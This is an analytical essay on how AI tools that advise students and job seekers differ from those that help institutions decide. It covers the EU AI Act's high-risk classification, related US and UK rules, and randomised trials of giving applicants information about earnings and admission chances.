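# AI systems that inform rather than decide: how far they steer education and career choices, and what oversight that warrants

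## What informational AI is and why it is supervised lightly

AI systems now help many people choose a degree, a training course or a job. Some of these systems make suggestions that the person choosing can accept or ignore. Universities, employers and public agencies use other systems to help decide whom to admit, hire or assign. Lawmakers usually put lighter duties on systems that make suggestions to individuals than on those that help institutions decide.

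In China, students who have taken the gaokao, the national college entrance examination, can enter their score, provincial ranking, subjects and preferences into a free AI assistant, which returns a list of recommended universities and majors. *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (Xinhua, 2026) describes such services from Baidu and other internet companies, and *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Education runs one too. Students still file their own applications and don't have to follow the recommendations. Wang Yuxin, a student in Tianjin, told Xinhua that she would use AI to find universities that match her ranking, but would trust her teachers and parents first if they disagreed with it.

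Suppose the same student applies to Virginia Tech, an American university that received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. According to the university's *Updates to 2025-26 undergraduate admissions process* (2025), one member of staff and one AI model each score her essays. If the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. The university stresses that the model only confirms a human score and that staff make every final decision. But the model's output goes to the university and can prompt a second human reading, which can affect the mark. Other colleges have similar arrangements. At the California Institute of Technology, a chatbot interviews applicants on video about research they have submitted, and faculty review the interview, according to *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*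 (Gecker, 2025).

The Chinese assistant is an informational system, meaning that its output goes to the person making the choice and binds nobody. Virginia Tech's essay reader is a decisional system, meaning that it makes an institution's decision about a person or contributes to it. The two kinds of system may produce almost the same content, but they differ in who receives it and what the recipient can do with it. Advice that a student is ready for an advanced course is decisional if it goes to the teachers who place students, but informational if it goes to a student wondering what to apply for. *Education and vocational training*, a page of European Commission guidance on the EU's AI Act, gives examples that place these two cases in different legal categories.

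Signposting means pointing a person towards particular courses, jobs or services without deciding whether the person gets them. For example, Anthropic, an AI company, is helping to build an assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website, that is meant to give job seekers career advice and route them to suitable services. Steering means changing what people choose through a system's content or presentation, whether or not anyone intended the change. By this definition, a fact presented without advice may steer people a great deal, and signposting steers nobody if everyone ignores it.

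### Four kinds of output

An assistant of this sort can give a student general facts, such as an application deadline or last year's lowest admitted score. It can also tell her about her own chances, for instance that applicants with her ranking usually get into a given programme. It can put programmes in order or recommend one. A single conversation may include all four, and the European Commission's advice to students on finding a programme presents AI as a help with suggestions, comparisons and deadlines.

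All four may count as informational. In its guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission says the heavier rules do not cover a university chatbot that gives only general information about admission, or a platform that recommends programmes and institutions to secondary school students. The French tool MonProjetSup is closer to the recommendation platform. LaBRI, the computer science laboratory that developed it, says pupils receive personalised suggestions of degree programmes, with their teacher's support, well before they submit their choices on Parcoursup, the national application platform.

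The four kinds differ in how a designer can use them to steer a student and in how she can protect herself. She can check a deadline on the university's website, and she has reason to, because AI tools sometimes invent whole majors, as one commentator told Zhang. With general facts, an omission is harder to notice than an error. What she learns about her chances depends on an estimate and on how it is worded. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) cite a finding that people agree to risky medical procedures far more readily when they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than when they hear the equivalent statement that 10 percent are dead.

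Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria is the better comparison for rankings. They imagine a director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put the food in some order, so she cannot avoid affecting what people eat. A list of degree programmes also has to put something first. A student cannot check a ranking the way she checks a deadline, because there is no right answer to compare it with. The order depends on how much weight the designers gave to salaries, distance from home or the odds of admission. A recommendation also hides this weighting, and it shows the student fewer alternatives.

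### The argument for lighter oversight

The case for supervising informational systems lightly has four premises:

1. The person can refuse what the system suggests.
2. Freedom to refuse keeps the system's influence small.
3. Small influence means small harm.
4. Oversight should follow harm.

If all four hold, informational systems need less oversight than decisional ones. EU law reflects part of this reasoning. Skadden's *European Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the AI Act makes an exception for systems unlikely to do serious harm, and that a system can qualify if it does not materially affect a decision's outcome. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) say the Act sorts systems by the risks they pose.

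An informational system's output binds nobody, so by definition a person can refuse it. To refuse in practice, she must know that other options exist, have some way of finding them, and face no penalty for refusing. A job seeker whose benefits depended on following up each suggestion would have little freedom to refuse, even if the software only made suggestions. Testing this premise would require evidence on how often people look past the first few results, whether anyone penalises them for ignoring advice, and whether they have another adviser to turn to. Many people have no other adviser. Almost a quarter of American schools have no counsellor, according to The Markup's *AI chatbots can cushion the high school counselor shortage*, and California had 464 pupils to each counsellor when ChatGPT appeared.

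Experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether freedom to refuse keeps influence small. Sunstein and Thaler, who value that freedom, give reason to doubt that it does. They want institutions to steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to opt out, but they also hold that the design of a choice has "surprisingly powerful influences" on what people do. Their leading example is a default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. When some American employers enrolled workers in a retirement savings plan unless they opted out, instead of waiting for them to sign up, enrolment rose dramatically, even though every worker could still leave.

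A default is one sort of nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that alters behaviour without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. Thaler and Sunstein's definition, which *What Is a Nudge?* quotes, requires that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid", so the freedom to refuse one cannot by itself show that its effect is small. The savings plans do not settle how far course advice steers people either, because a worker who does nothing is enrolled, while a school leaver who does nothing with her list of courses ends up with no application. She also has far more reason to think about her degree than most people have to think about a pension form. Evidence of how far such lists move people has to come from trials of lists, or of something close to them.

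A system that influences each user only slightly may still do considerable harm if it has many users. Baidu's assistant had more than 10 million users on a single day in June 2025, according to media reports cited by Xinhua. If a flaw in a tool of that size sent one user in a hundred to a worse programme, it would affect 100,000 people, even though each user's risk was small. Giving many people similar advice can also cause problems that advising one person would not. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports that education experts in China have warned of a surge in similar applications. But changing someone's choice is not harmful in itself, and a student who learns of a good programme she had never heard of benefits. To test whether small influence means small harm, researchers would have to follow the people whose choices the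 advice changed and see whether they got in, finished, and found work they were happy with, and whether the losses fell on particular groups.

The premise that oversight should follow harm is a judgement about what rules are for, so no experiment can prove it, though evidence can inform it. Rules have drawbacks too, and one that drove free tools off the market would hurt the students with the fewest alternatives. Xinhua reports that some private consultants in China charge tens of thousands of yuan for the guidance that an assistant gives away. A regulator who accepts the premise therefore has to compare the harm a tool does with the harm of going without it, and needs to know how much of the tool's harm a given rule would prevent.

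Another argument for the distinction would hold even if trials found that suggestions influence a great many people. A university that turns an applicant down imposes a decision on her, so she can reasonably demand its reasons and a way to appeal. When an assistant leaves a programme off her list, nobody has refused her anything and she can still apply. The European Commission comes close to this argument in its guidance, explaining that an admissions system's output directly affects an applicant's right to study, while a matching platform helps students make their own decision.

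This is a good argument against giving people a formal appeal against a suggestion. It is a much weaker excuse for a false statement about entry requirements, or for a ranking in which colleges paid for their places, because both mislead the student about a choice she is supposed to make herself. Sunstein and Thaler raise a deeper problem by arguing that people's true preferences "do not formally exist" where the arrangement of options significantly affects what they pick. In that case, it is harder to maintain that the choice was wholly the chooser's. One could reply that it is still up to the student to form her own preference. Evidence would help here too, such as whether students stand by a choice after they see the same programmes in a different order or learn why the list looked as it did.

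### How an experiment isolates influence

Asking people what influenced them is the easiest way to study steering, but it gives weak evidence. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges* (Prothero, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 5,000 American high school students by the consulting company EAB. About one in five said they had taken a college off their list because of something a chatbot told them, but some of them would have dropped it anyway, after a visit or a look at the fees. Comparing students who use AI with students who do not is little better, since the users may be more ambitious to begin with or have less help at home.

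A randomised field experiment avoids this problem. Researchers take people who face a real choice, randomly choose who receives advice, and later compare what the two groups did. Because the groups are formed at random, they differ at the start only by chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, a guide from a research network that runs such trials, gives an example from Indonesia. Researchers randomly chose villages whose poor households would get cards explaining their right to subsidised rice, and in some of those villages the cards also gave the official price. Households with the price on their cards paid no less for their rice, but received more of it. Because the cards differed in this extra information, the researchers could attribute the difference to it. The same design can test individual features of an AI adviser.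 If one group sees programmes in alphabetical order and another sees the same programmes ranked, any difference between their applications beyond chance is the effect of the ranking.

Suppose researchers randomly choose 10,000 of 20,000 school leavers and offer them an AI assistant. Of those offered it, 4,300 (43%) apply for engineering, compared with 4,000 (40%) of the others. The difference between the two percentages is 3 percentage points (pp). Reporting a 7.5% rise would be equally correct, since 300 is 7.5% of 4,000, but it would make the difference sound much bigger.

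In the Inter-American Development Bank's terms, these 3 pp are the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between everyone offered the treatment and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. If only half of the first group opened the assistant, the people who ignored it would dilute the average, as J-PAL's *Threats and Analysis* explains. If the offer had no effect on them, all 300 extra applications would have come from the 5,000 who opened it, and the effect on those users would be 6 pp. The 3 pp figure measures an assistant's effect on a whole year group, and the 6 pp figure its effect on the people who consult it.

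To compare this trial with one that measured an outcome such as expected salary, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (the spread) of its outcome, which gives a standardised effect. A yes-or-no outcome at 40% has a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the standardised effect here is 0.03 divided by 0.49, or roughly 0.06.

A trial needs a large sample to show that influence is small. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points. With 1,000 in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about −1.3 to 7.3 points. A small trial that finds no statistically significant effect may therefore be compatible with a fairly large effect.

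Even a large trial can miss effects that arise when people compete for places. Students also share lists with friends, so some of the advice reaches the comparison group. Researchers often deal with this by randomising whole schools, but crowding is harder to handle. J-PAL gives the example of job training, which can make competition tougher for people who never received it. Popular degrees also have a limited number of places, so an assistant that helps a few thousand students in a trial may help them less, or do some harm to others, once ten million people are reading similar lists.

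## How laws separate informing from deciding

A law can apply to an AI system without a trial of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's provider, usually the organisation that develops it or has it developed, must classify it before putting it on the market. There may be no users to study at that point, so the provider classifies the system by what it is for.

The most detailed account of the procedure is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The accompanying web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still presented the text as a draft in September. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version in its guide *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, so some of the examples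 may change. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The list of high-risk uses

A system can be high-risk under the Act either because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a formal procedure.

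Point 3 of the annex covers education and vocational training, with four uses:

- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to institutions and programmes
- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can enter
- watching for cheating during tests

Point 4 covers employment. It includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also includes systems for managing people at work, such as those that inform promotions and dismissals or monitor performance.

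The European Commission says it included the education entries because these systems can determine the course of someone's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. On recruitment, it adds that employers have more power and information than candidates. The reason given for education would apply just as well to advice on which degree to take, but the list does not include helping someone choose what to apply for. All four education uses on it involve an institution judging, placing or watching a learner.

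Organisations may still sell and use high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that providers have significant risk management and governance duties for each system. The people who oversee such a system must also be able to override it.

### What the provider says the system is for

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documentation. The European Commission calls this purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is on the list. Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the list. If a European university copied Virginia Tech's essay reader, the copy would count as an admissions system even though staff made every final decision.

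The European Commission regards a system as high-risk if its provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses, even if the terms of service exclude them. It takes the same view of a general-purpose assistant whose provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the listed uses. On that reading, a general chatbot could become high-risk because an admissions office might use it to score applications. The number of students who ask it what to study would not affect its classification, because advising them is not a listed use.

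An institution can also change a system's risk class by changing its purpose. Suppose a school buys a tool that suggests courses to pupils, and staff then start using the suggestions to decide who may enter an advanced class. The tool is now used to assess what level of education a pupil can access, which is a high-risk purpose under the Act. The school may therefore have to take on a provider's duties, even though the software has not changed.

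Providers classify their own systems, but national market surveillance authorities can check the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A provider cannot avoid them by splitting an admissions tool into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission wants authorities to assess the combination as a single system.

### The filter for minor tasks

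Some listed systems do little more than clerical work, and the Article 6(3) filter releases them from high-risk status. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by pointing out ambiguous wording in a teacher's exam.
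3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that flags a teacher's unusual grades is an example.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for instance by suggesting questions that a teacher could use to find out whether a student is ready for a course.

The idea behind the filter is that such systems typically do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision, meaning they do not affect its substance. But a provider only checks the four conditions and does not assess the system's influence or risk separately. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly and with material influence in mind. Giving documents a score or rank, for example, goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory,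 but one that recommends an outcome in a particular case is not. The provider does not have to count how often officials follow the recommendation.

A listed system that profiles people cannot use the filter. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their performance, interests or behaviour. Grouping people by age alone does not necessarily count. In the Commission's example, a tool that compares recruiters' decisions with earlier ones might qualify as pattern detection, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

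The copied essay reader would probably fail for the same reason. It evaluates an applicant's abilities from something she wrote, which looks like profiling, and no filter condition exempts a system that profiles people. This would apply even if the model only checked a score that a person had already given, as its university could argue.

These questions never arise for a student guidance tool. The filter applies only to systems that Annex III covers, so the provider of an unlisted tool does not have to show that the tool leaves decisions unaffected. A guidance tool would probably fail that test. A platform that matches pupils to degrees must assess what would suit them, which is close to the definition of profiling. It also recommends particular programmes to a particular person, and the Commission treats a system as playing a decisive role when it gives an official a recommendation on an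 individual case. The platform remains outside the high-risk class because the decision it influences is the pupil's own.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* instead describes material influence on employment decisions as the key issue in the Commission's employment guidance. This is partly right. The Commission says a system evaluates candidates if it appreciably influences the selection process, so influence also helps determine which systems are on the high-risk list. The Commission also excludes a university's admissions chatbot, partly on the grounds that it cannot materially influence decision-making. But these passages concern decisions made by an employer or a university, and they don't cover how far the chatbot changes a student's mind about applying.

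A provider that uses the filter must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, simplified the registration but kept it mandatory. A tool that sorts application files therefore has to appear in the database, while one that recommends degrees to every school leaver in a country does not. Researchers studying how such recommenders steer people could not use the database to find them.

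### Similar advice, different recipients

The European Commission's examples show how the line works in practice. Those in the table come from its education page and its jobs page, *Employment*.

| System | Who uses the output | High-risk? | The Commission's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform that recommends degrees and institutions | Secondary school students | No | It informs their own decision and does not determine admission |
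| Personalised recommendations of courses, programmes or certificates | Students | No | The provider does not intend it for institutions |
| University chatbot on admission requirements | Prospective students | No | It gives only general information and guidance |
| Recommender that ranks vacancies for a candidate | The candidate | No | The candidate controls it, outside the recruitment process |
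| Placement tool that recommends a course level | Educators | Yes | A mistake could damage a student's opportunities |
| Tool that matches people to apprenticeships | A regional employment agency | Yes | It assigns people to training and profiles them |
| Tool that ranks candidates or suggests postings for job seekers | Agency caseworkers | Yes | It affects who gets referred and which vacancies job seekers see |
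| Targeted job advertisements on social media | Advertisers, to reach chosen users | Yes | It affects who learns about a vacancy |

An employment agency could use the same ranking model in two places. On its website, job seekers see the ten vacancies the model ranks highest for them. In its offices, caseworkers see the same ten and pass them on. The website version matches the Commission's example of a system outside the high-risk class, while the office version matches its example of one inside. These classifications would not change even if a trial found that people followed the website's suggestions more closely than their caseworker's.

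The two still differ, because the caseworker can leave out a vacancy, or put one candidate forward to an employer and pass over another, and the job seeker may never find out. The Commission notes that caseworkers with many applications may rely heavily on such a system. An institution is then using the ranking to treat people differently, even if each person receives only a suggestion.

Targeted job advertising fits the pattern less well because it informs the person who will decide whether to apply. The Commission includes it because targeting determines who learns of a vacancy and who feels encouraged to apply. It excludes adverts that depend only on where they appear, since anyone who visits the page can see them. It also excludes targeting by objective job requirements, such as a professional licence, and adverts for an employer's general reputation.

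That reasoning would extend quite naturally to courses, since a recommender that never shows a pupil a certain degree also affects whether she hears of it. One objection is that the pupil chooses to consult the recommender and can look elsewhere, whereas someone outside an advert's audience doesn't know she missed anything. But this objection does not apply to a university that pays to show its degrees to some teenagers and not to others, and point 3 does not list targeted advertising by educational institutions.

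Commercial job boards are harder to classify. The Commission defines a job advertisement as an active sign that an employer wants candidates for a specific vacancy, which describes nearly every listing on a board. If the board uses each visitor's profile to choose which listings to show, it resembles both the recommender that candidates control and the targeted advertising that employers buy. The examples do not resolve that case, although equality bodies have already ruled on how platforms deliver job adverts.

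It is also unclear whether a course recommender that a university offers its own students counts as high-risk. The Commission excludes personalised recommendations because, it says, they are not for institutions to use. Yet its account of high-risk uses describes systems that recommend calculus or number theory to a student with a talent for mathematics. The difference seems to be whether staff act on the output. If so, France's MonProjetSup, which pupils use with their teachers' support, would not be high-risk as long as teachers used it to help pupils think and not to decide which track they could enter.

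### Why the Commission leaves personal advice out

The Commission's main reason, that these tools support people's own decisions, is strongest where using them is optional. A candidate can choose whether to open a job recommender and what to do with its answers, whereas an applicant cannot avoid a university's admissions system. The Commission also describes recruitment as unequal, with employers knowing more and having more power than candidates. This account supports the conclusion, which the Commission does not draw, that a tool on the candidate's side might make recruitment fairer. The Commission also wants to spare most systems in the listed areas unnecessary burdens, so the Act covers specific uses and not education or employment as a whole.

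A test based on purpose also lets a provider learn its duties before launch by comparing its plans with a list. If the test were based on measured influence, the provider might not know its duties until after launch, and those duties could change as users came to trust the system more.

Some of the high-risk duties would also be hard to apply to advice that people seek for themselves. The Act requires human oversight, which in an admissions office means staff who understand the model and can overrule it, but a student using a tool at home can already reject its advice. The student would not have a deployer's duties either, because the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

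These are good reasons not to apply the whole high-risk regime to personal advice, but none of them depends on how far the advice steers people. The Commission's examples are based on who uses a system and for what, and include no measurements. A matching platform would not be classed as high-risk even if nine out of ten pupils applied to whatever it ranked first.

Such a finding could matter in the Commission's mandatory annual review of the list. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use in a listed area if the use poses at least as great a risk as those already listed. It must consider, among other things, how far people depend on a system's output and whether they can reasonably opt out. A job seeker with no other adviser might have a stronger case on those criteria than the Commission's examples suggest.

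### The duties that remain, and when they begin

Providers of unlisted systems still have legal duties. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices. Two could involve advice: harmful manipulation or deception, and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

The manipulation ban is the closest the Act comes to a rule about steering. It prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour. The distortion must seriously impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. If an assistant falsely told a pupil that a course would close within the hour, and she applied because of it, the false deadline would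 look like a deceptive technique, but an authority would still have to show actual or likely significant harm. An honest ranking would not break the ban, even if it changed where thousands of people applied.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, which could include school pupils and people out of work. It can apply without deception, but here too the system must materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

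The Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) says they should help people recognise when they are dealing with AI. The law firm COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* stresses that postponing other parts of the Act did not move that date. A student who chats with an admissions assistant must therefore be told that it is a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative AI must also mark their systems' output, although those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These duties do not require a provider to explain why one degree ranks above another.

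Other EU laws fill part of that gap. Consumer law prohibits traders from hiding that someone paid for a higher place in search results. Data protection law applies whenever a tool uses personal data, so a provider that builds a profile of a pupil needs a legal basis and must tell her what it does with her data. The amended Act also allows providers of systems outside the high-risk class to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases, but it expressly does not require them to look for those biases.

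The duties that come with high-risk status under the AI Act do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the Act therefore treats a system that scores applicants much like one that recommends courses to them, and it will treat them very differently only a year later. Even then, a type of system that was on the market before the rules applied can continue without new duties until its design changes significantly. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any event.

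### Tests in other laws

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Read literally, the article does not cover any score that a person looks at before deciding.

The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the applicant's score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get an explanation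 from neither organisation, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

An institution's actual reliance on a score matters under the ruling, whereas the AI Act goes by a system's intended purpose. If a university nearly always followed a supplier's automated admission scores, the scoring could fall under Article 22 even though staff signed each letter. The ruling is harder to extend to advice. A student may draw strongly on a recommendation, but she is still deciding for herself, and Article 22 concerns decisions that others make about her.

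Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance on automated decisions that targeted advertising usually does not affect people significantly enough for the rules to apply, but that it can, for instance when it exploits a known vulnerability. By that logic, choosing what to show a student might in an extreme case count as a decision about her.

California's privacy agency adopted narrower rules on automated decision-making technology. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision, such as whether to admit or hire someone. Earlier drafts also covered technology that was a key factor in a human decision. The final rules do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews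 it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A for-profit college whose staff reviewed every AI score in this way would therefore not be covered in California, although the EU would list the same system as high-risk.

A course recommender falls outside California's rules for a different reason: the business neither grants nor refuses the student a place. The agency also excludes advertising. However, the employment regulations of another Californian body, the Civil Rights Council, apply anti-discrimination law to automated systems, including software that directs job advertisements to targeted groups.

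Colorado's 2024 AI law used a broader test. It covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. Consequential decisions were those that materially affected whether someone got an opportunity, such as a job or a place in education, or on what terms. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted the decision and could alter the result, so having a human make the decision did not exempt the system.

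The 2024 text also exempted conversational software that gives information, makes referrals or recommendations and answers questions, if its terms of use forbade discriminatory or harmful content. The exemption no longer applied if the software became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Colorado's legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and efforts to narrow or replace it continued into that year. The original wording is therefore a better guide to how a legislature can exempt advice than to what companies in Colorado must do now.

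The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a disclosure policy and sets no conditions that a tool must meet before use. It applies to central government departments and to some public bodies that provide services or deal regularly with the public. They must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect. They must also publish one for any tool that interacts directly with the public, even if it plays no part in an official decision.

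The assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK would fall under this rule if a department ran it. The record would cover the assistant's purpose, how it works, the data it uses and the risks the department has identified. The standard would not require a private company or a university offering the same assistant to publish anything. It also does not require a department to find out how far its assistant changes the jobs people apply for.

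## Field experiments that gave students new information

Researchers measured how information changes education choices long before AI assistants could supply it. In a typical experiment, they corrected a mistaken belief that many students shared. Most of these experiments used leaflets, websites or a few spoken sentences, with much the same content as an AI assistant gives today.

### How a corrected belief changes an application

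Information changes an application in four steps:

1. A student has a wrong belief about what a course costs, what its graduates earn or whether she would get in.
2. She receives a correction, notices it and believes it.
3. The correction changes how she ranks her options.
4. She changes her application while she still can.

Suppose a student lists programmes in order of preference, and an algorithm places her in the highest one that will admit her. Her favourite is worth 100 points to her, and she thinks she has a 90% chance of getting in. A safer programme, which would certainly admit her, is worth 60 points, but the effort of looking into it and adding it to her list is equivalent to losing 10 points. She would need the safer programme only if her favourite rejected her, so she values adding it at 10% of 60, or 6 points, and leaves it off. If her true chance at the favourite is 30%, adding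 the safer programme is worth 70% of 60, or 42 points, so she should add it once she learns the true figure.

The same arithmetic shows who should not respond. A student who already knew that her chance was 30% will have listed the safer programme. For a student whose true chance is 85%, adding it is worth 9 points, which is still less than the effort. A student who has no safer programme within reach, or who has missed the deadline, cannot act on the information. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, add that students will not respond to corrections about things they care little about, such as graduate pay if they are choosing for other reasons.

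An experiment may find no effect because the students were already well informed, did not care about the information, or were unable to act on it. Application data alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the most useful studies also measure what students believe.

### Telling students what graduates earn

In 2001, men in the Dominican Republic who had finished secondary school earned about 41% more than men who had stopped after primary school, yet most boys did not finish. For *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, Jensen asked 2,250 boys in their last compulsory year what they expected to earn with and without a secondary education. On average they expected a difference of 329 pesos a month, but the actual difference, according to Jensen's household survey, was 1,299 pesos. At a random half of the schools, interviewers then read out the actual average earnings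 and repeated the main figures.

Four to six months later, the boys who had heard the figures had raised their estimate of the difference by 367 pesos more than the other boys had. Over the next four years, they completed an average of 0.20 more years of schooling than the other boys. They were also about 2 percentage points more likely to finish secondary school, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

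Boys from poorer households changed their beliefs almost as much as boys from households above the median income, by 344 pesos compared with 386. But the poorer boys' schooling hardly changed, while the other boys completed 0.33 more years. This is what one would expect if the poorer boys believed the figures but could not afford to act on them. Jensen did not design the trial around income, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

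Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman (2015), in *The Effects of Earnings Disclosure on College Enrollment Decisions*, ran a larger trial with the Chilean government, which built it into the 2012 student loan application process. In an online survey, 49,166 applicants listed the degrees they planned to apply for and estimated each degree's cost and its graduates' earnings. Those planning to apply for the lowest-earning tenth of degrees overestimated a typical graduate's earnings by 139%, compared with what past graduates had earned, while those planning to apply for the highest-earning tenth underestimated them.

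Hastings and colleagues explain both errors with one model. A student who has only a vague idea of what a particular degree pays falls back on what she thinks graduates earn in general:

expected earnings = b + α × (the degree's true earnings) + (1 − α) × (average earnings across degrees)

Here b is general optimism, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the quality of the student's information about that degree. With earnings on a logarithmic scale, the survey answers imply that α is about 0.43, so students perceived a little over two-fifths of the real gap between a degree and the average. Students' imprecise information benefited the worst-paid degrees most, and would have done so even without misleading advertising.

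After the survey, a randomly chosen group of students saw an extra page. It showed the earnings and costs of each degree they had named, and summarized how graduates fared financially compared with people who had not gone to college. It also showed whether a similar institution offered the same subject with a better return, and linked to a searchable database that listed the best returns first. The trial tested facts, suggestions and a ranking together, so its results do not show the effect of each one separately.

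The page reduced enrolment in the bottom third of degrees by 3.3%, or about 1 percentage point, since those degrees by definition held a third of the comparison group. The page did not change whether people enrolled in college. Predicted earnings for the degrees students chose rose by 1.4%, and by 3.2% among poorer students with low test scores, who were the most likely to enter badly paid degrees.

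The results on cost help test how the information worked. Applicants already had a fair idea of what their degrees cost. Those choosing the most expensive degrees guessed 15% too low on average, and those choosing the cheapest guessed 3% too high. The page shifted some of them towards better-paid degrees but not towards cheaper ones.

Students' errors about earnings were large, but correcting them changed their choices only slightly. According to the paper's model, students who saw the page gave earnings 32% more weight when they chose, but they also had strong preferences for particular institutions and subjects. For example, someone who wants to be a chef may still want to be one after learning that cookery graduates earn little.

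The effect might have been larger in the whole population. Only 30% of the ministry's emails led to a completed survey, and the people who responded had higher test scores and came from better-off schools than those who did not.

### Telling applicants their chances of admission

The closest precedent for an AI adviser is a website that Chile's education ministry now offers to university applicants nationwide. Applicants in Chile rank programmes on a central platform, and an algorithm places each applicant in the highest-ranked programme their score is high enough for. Nobody knows a programme's cutoff, the score of the last person admitted, until the process is over.

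When Larroucau and colleagues surveyed applicants who had left space on their lists, 31% had omitted the programme they liked best. Most of these had no realistic chance of getting in, but at least 8% did. Others were too confident and listed only programmes that were likely to reject them. This second mistake seems rarer, but it can leave a student with no place.

In the 2022 admissions round, the ministry emailed a link to a personal website to everyone who had applied in the first two days of a five-day window, while they could still change their lists. Of those who completed an application, 107,663 had received the email. To estimate their chances, the software worked out how many people had yet to apply, added simulated applicants to stand in for them and ran the official assignment algorithm. It did this 1,000 times to get a range of likely cutoffs for each programme.

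The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to one of four versions of the site. All four gave general facts about the programmes on the applicant's list, such as fees and length. One gave only these facts, and another also suggested four fields of study. A third added the scores of the first and last students admitted to each listed programme in the previous two years.

The fourth version showed these scores and personal alerts. A red warning appeared beside any programme where the applicant's chance of admission was below 1%. If her chance of getting a place anywhere was below 99%, the site advised her to add safer programmes. If she was almost certain to get her first choice, it suggested that she consider more ambitious ones.

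The table compares the third and fourth versions with the two that had no information about admission chances. It covers only the 29% of applicants who opened the site, a share that was almost the same in all four groups.

| Version | Changed their list | Got a place, if their original list would have left them without one | Got a place or a better one, and was still there two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
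| No information on chances | 13.5% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Past admission scores | +1.3 pp | +0.3 pp | +0.2 pp |
| Past scores and personal alerts | +1.4 pp | +1.2 pp | +0.7 pp |

Larroucau and colleagues report the 1.2-point gain as a 44% increase. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.3 points, and the p-value is about 0.10 after adjustment for testing several outcomes. Roughly 1,600 of the people who opened the version with alerts were in this position, so the estimate amounts to about 20 extra students with a place. If we also count those who never opened the site, the gain falls to about 0.3 points. The statistical evidence for the two-year result is stronger, with an adjusted p-value of 0.01.

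The paper concludes that alerts worked where past scores alone did not. This is less certain than it looks for getting a place, because the two estimates are 0.9 points apart and each has a standard error of more than half a point, so the difference could be chance. The contrast in the last column is clearer.
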